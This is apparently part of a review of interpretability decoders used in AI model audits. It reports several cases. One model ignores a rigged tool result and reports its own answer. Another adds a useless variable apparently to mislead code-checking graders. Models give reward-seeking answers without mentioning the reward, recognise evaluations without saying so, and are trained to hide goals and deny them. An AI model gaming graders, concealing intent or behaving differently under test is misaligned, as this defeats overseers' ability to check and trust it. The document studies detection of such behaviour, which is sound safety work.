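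Planted cases don't adapt to the decoder, so developers also need testers who know how it works and try to defeat it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used standard attacks that weren't designed for its method, and the researchers say the results therefore can't establish security. None of the studies in this section tested an activation oracle or an NLA against an adaptive attacker. Until someone does, developers can't use a low miss rate on drift or planted secrets to estimate how often an adversary would succeed.

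## Decoders in real model audits

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The auditors had planted none of the behaviours they investigated, so they had no known answers to check the NLA's descriptions against. They used the descriptions to form a hypothesis, then looked for other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the main cases. The other evidence supports the hypothesis much better in some than in others.

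### From a reading to a finding

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned another foreign language.

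The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA, but proving that these examples caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without them.

It is less certain that the NLA read the language from the activations. Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from early versions of the target model, so the verbalizer may have learned the same unwanted behavior from the same data. It could then have recovered some of the English text and guessed "Russian" itself. In this case, the auditors would have found the right cause whether the NLA read the language or guessed it.

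The second case began with automated tests in which Opus 4.6 ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

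They checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. The graph supports the account of the calculation but doesn't test the conclusion about intent. That conclusion relies on the absence of any mention of deception at earlier tokens, which is weak evidence because NLAs can miss concepts that are present.

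The third case comes from the training of Mythos Preview. A task prohibited macros, but the model used one and defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. akulakov's blog post *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that nothing else in the script used this variable and that the NLA described it as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader.

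Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a toy test on a different model, Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without this system prompt and almost always gave an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The "reward" and "penalty" experiment in the first section used the same setup, and there the edited description changed the model's answers more effectively than a random vector.

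The toy test shows that an NLA's description can capture information about a reward that affects behaviour, but it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was trying to do. The result is also fragile, because the share of even answers changed with the size of the reward and the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of Opus 4.6. The best evidence that Mythos Preview was trying to mislead a grader is the useless variable, which anyone could have found by reading the script.

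### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Auditors usually look for this *evaluation awareness* by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but those remarks can become rarer while recognition improves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

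Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words:

1. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. The NLA described the activation at each token.
3. A language model graded whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation.
4. They flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

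The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to the model being tested from descriptions of material that resembles an exam. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, while a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic reports that the method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Ten of sixteen evaluations had a flag rate above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

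#### What the any-of-50 rule does to errors

As with drift alarms on several activations, flagging a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 multiplies small error rates. If each description had a 1% chance of a false positive and the tokens were independent, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

The 97% agreement is therefore weak evidence about false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, the rule would flag 78% of transcripts. The transcripts from real use are much better evidence. The rule flagged 4% of them, which corresponds to a false positive in only about 1 in 1,200 descriptions, again assuming independence.

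The flag rate in the controls is also uncertain, because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 6% on a coding evaluation would therefore mean little, but the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to explain as noise.

The same arithmetic applies to misses. If only 1% of a transcript's tokens reveal awareness, a sample of 50 will contain none of them about 61% of the time. Reading more tokens takes a lot of compute, since the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or 25,000 per transcript for a sample of 50.

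The NLA method sometimes missed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested in a simulated scenario where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and could blackmail him over an affair. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the method flagged that suspicion. The written suspicion took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, so sampling tokens at random could easily miss it. But sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention a test either.

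Results for Mythos Preview point the same way. In its *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's testing, Anthropic has a section on measuring unspoken awareness. An online summary of the card, *Evaluation Awareness*, gives this breakdown of the model's turns:

| Awareness found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
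| In both | 0.3% |

A model's written statement that it may be in a test is about the best evidence of awareness auditors can get. The activation reading missed nearly three quarters of the turns with such statements (0.8 out of 1.1), excluding unclear ones. This suggests that the method misses a lot of awareness, so a low rate of detected awareness is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test.

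The reported rate of test awareness also depends on whether it is counted per transcript or per turn. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. Awareness appeared in the activations in only 6.8% of turns, but if turns were independent, about 30% of five-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn.

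#### Three ways to change the model's suspicion

Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test, then checked whether the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected.

| Change | Effect on flagged transcripts |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher on most evaluations |
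| Steering towards or against awareness, six evaluations | Rose and fell as expected on all six |
| More realistic prompts, eleven evaluations | Equal or lower on all eleven, with several differences within noise |

The first and third changes alter the text, so an NLA that only recovered test-like wording could produce the same pattern. Steering is more informative. The researchers took the difference between activations on a prompt about being tested and activations on a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted it at every layer.

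Adding the difference plants a signal, so the increase in mentions of tests shows that the NLA can detect the concept. Subtracting it is more informative because this reduced mentions that had appeared without a planted signal, which means the NLA's descriptions depended on something in the activations related to being tested. A model could still represent the idea of a test without concluding that it was in one.

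The researchers caution that the measure isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### A model that marks its own awareness

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives a model a visible sign that it believes it is being evaluated, since that belief can't be observed directly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they recognize an evaluation. Further training removed remarks about evaluations from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The presence or absence of § gives each answer a label for a decoder to predict.

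The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 14.8% of answers to ordinary chat prompts. When the researchers told the model it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark they tried, so the symbol isn't just a reaction to question format.

However, the symbol is a better sign that a question looks like a test item than that the model suspects the user is testing it. It was more common on prompts where the original Qwen had written that the question resembled a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), and slightly less common where Qwen had suspected that the user wanted to test it (−0.09). The symbol also fails in simulated office scenarios that include opportunities for blackmail, one of the kinds of test that matter most to safety auditors. It appeared in these only 0.4% of the time, even when the researchers told the model that it was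 in an evaluation.

The researchers trained an activation oracle on the original Qwen, so the oracle had no information about the symbol's meaning. They asked it the evaluation-or-deployment question from the first section and used the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) as the score. Three depths, two versions of the question and three ways of scoring (each order of the options, and the average of both) gave 18 variants.

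The best variant was a forced choice that named "deployment" first and used layer 48 at the last token before the model began to reason. The table gives this variant's AUROC for predicting the symbol, with and without the oracle's trained weights.

| Benchmark | Oracle | Without oracle training |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary chats) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with signs of testing) | 0.70 | 0.29 |
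| Triggers (agent tasks with signs of testing) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Median | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Even the median of 0.63 overstates the oracle's performance, because the researchers picked the best of 18 variants on the same benchmarks. With the same selection, the model without oracle training reached 0.58. Its 0.36 in the table is also about as far below chance as the oracle's 0.63 is above it, so its answers carried a similar amount of information in the wrong direction. The BBH result is also doubtful because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a decoder could do well there without detecting any awareness.

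Other methods were not much better. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66. When the researchers applied the same layer selection to twelve control directions unrelated to evaluation, the top few scored about 0.69. The best result, 0.72, came from the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation makes a model more likely to write.

These are failures to predict a later symbol, and the model may not yet have recognized the test at the time of the reading. A probe trained directly on the symbol would show whether the information was already there. The researchers didn't test an NLA, so their results don't refute the 50-token measure. Running an NLA on this model would test that measure more directly than any of the three changes above.

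### An oracle as a second reading

An auditor can also use a decoder to check another method. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model represents as false. They tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. For comparison, each version also denied goals it didn't have. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so an auditor can't tell which it is from the transcript alone.

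The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a version that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English but answers them correctly in Spanish. To find out whether the probe was at fault, the researchers gave an oracle the activations from the same input and asked, "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" The oracle's score was the probability of "No" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Its AUROC across the eight versions ranged from 0.80, on this version, to 1.00.

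The table shows the percentage of lies that each method caught when its threshold allowed at most 2% false alarms. The last column uses the probabilities that the target assigned to "No" and "Yes" when it was asked whether it had answered truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | Oracle | Probe | Target's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud provider | 99 | 94 | 89 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 92 | 48 | 74 |
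| Assumes the user is a man | 88 | 25 | 61 |
| Promotes itself | 44 | 17 | 43 |
| Steers towards animal welfare | 42 | 50 | 35 |
| Invents citations | 31 | 37 | 28 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 13 | 42 | 7 |
| Fails mathematics in English | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The oracle and the probe often differ widely, so running both could catch lies that one of them misses. On the mathematics version, both miss nearly every lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model doesn't fully believe it has the hidden goal in that context. When they put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation.

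Agreement between the two readers is weaker support, because both may miss the same things. The oracle's results also follow exactly the same order as the target's own answers. The oracle is built from the same base model as the target, so it may partly be repeating the answer the target would have given if asked. An auditor could have obtained most of that information without a decoder.

The researchers note that the target's activations were "slightly out of distribution" for the oracle, which had trained only on the original model. They didn't measure this drift. On five of the eight versions, the oracle's scores for lies mostly fell below 0.5, although the oracle still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. A user who treated the score as a probability would have accepted most of those lies as truthful.

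### Selected cases and counted failures

In the language case, the NLA's descriptions suggested a specific fault in the training data, which the auditors then found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't easily imagine a question to an oracle that would have led them to the same observation, because they had no reason to ask about a user's first language. Laboratory tasks with a known secret can't measure a decoder's ability to reveal problems that auditors wouldn't think to ask about, because the researchers already know what to ask.

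Results on laboratory tasks include failures, but the published audit cases are ones where a reading led to a useful finding. Anthropic doesn't report how many readings its auditors pursued without result. The same case studies could appear whether auditors confirmed three hypotheses out of four or three out of a hundred. NLAs would be an excellent guide at the first rate, but at the second, auditors would spend most of their time on false leads.

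Anthropic counted failures in an auditing game, where an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers had trained this version to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools but no NLA.

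This is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the runs with an NLA still failed. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model sometimes mentioned the motive, while those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not the motive. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had located the relevant feature there, but an auditor investigating an unknown motive wouldn't have this information.

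In all of these cases, Anthropic assessed its own tool on its own models. It also changed the auditing game's grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which it thought earlier rules had undervalued. The change may be reasonable, but it favours a tool that produces such evidence. Several outside groups have tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, but outsiders can't search Claude's training data or repeat the readings on its activations.

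According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the online summary, Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview card that the verbalizer may confabulate but treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence. That confidence is too high for claims about reasoning, because the evidence that repeated claims are more reliable comes only from claims about the input text. In its later account of NLAs, Anthropic is more careful and says it tries to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

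The verbalizer in the Mythos Preview audit came from an earlier version of that model, so the auditors were also relying on it to work despite changes between versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions but say they didn't study this carefully. They plan to include NLA checks for evaluation awareness in future audits. Anthropic could make those audits much more informative by reporting how many hypotheses the auditors tested and how many the independent checks confirmed.
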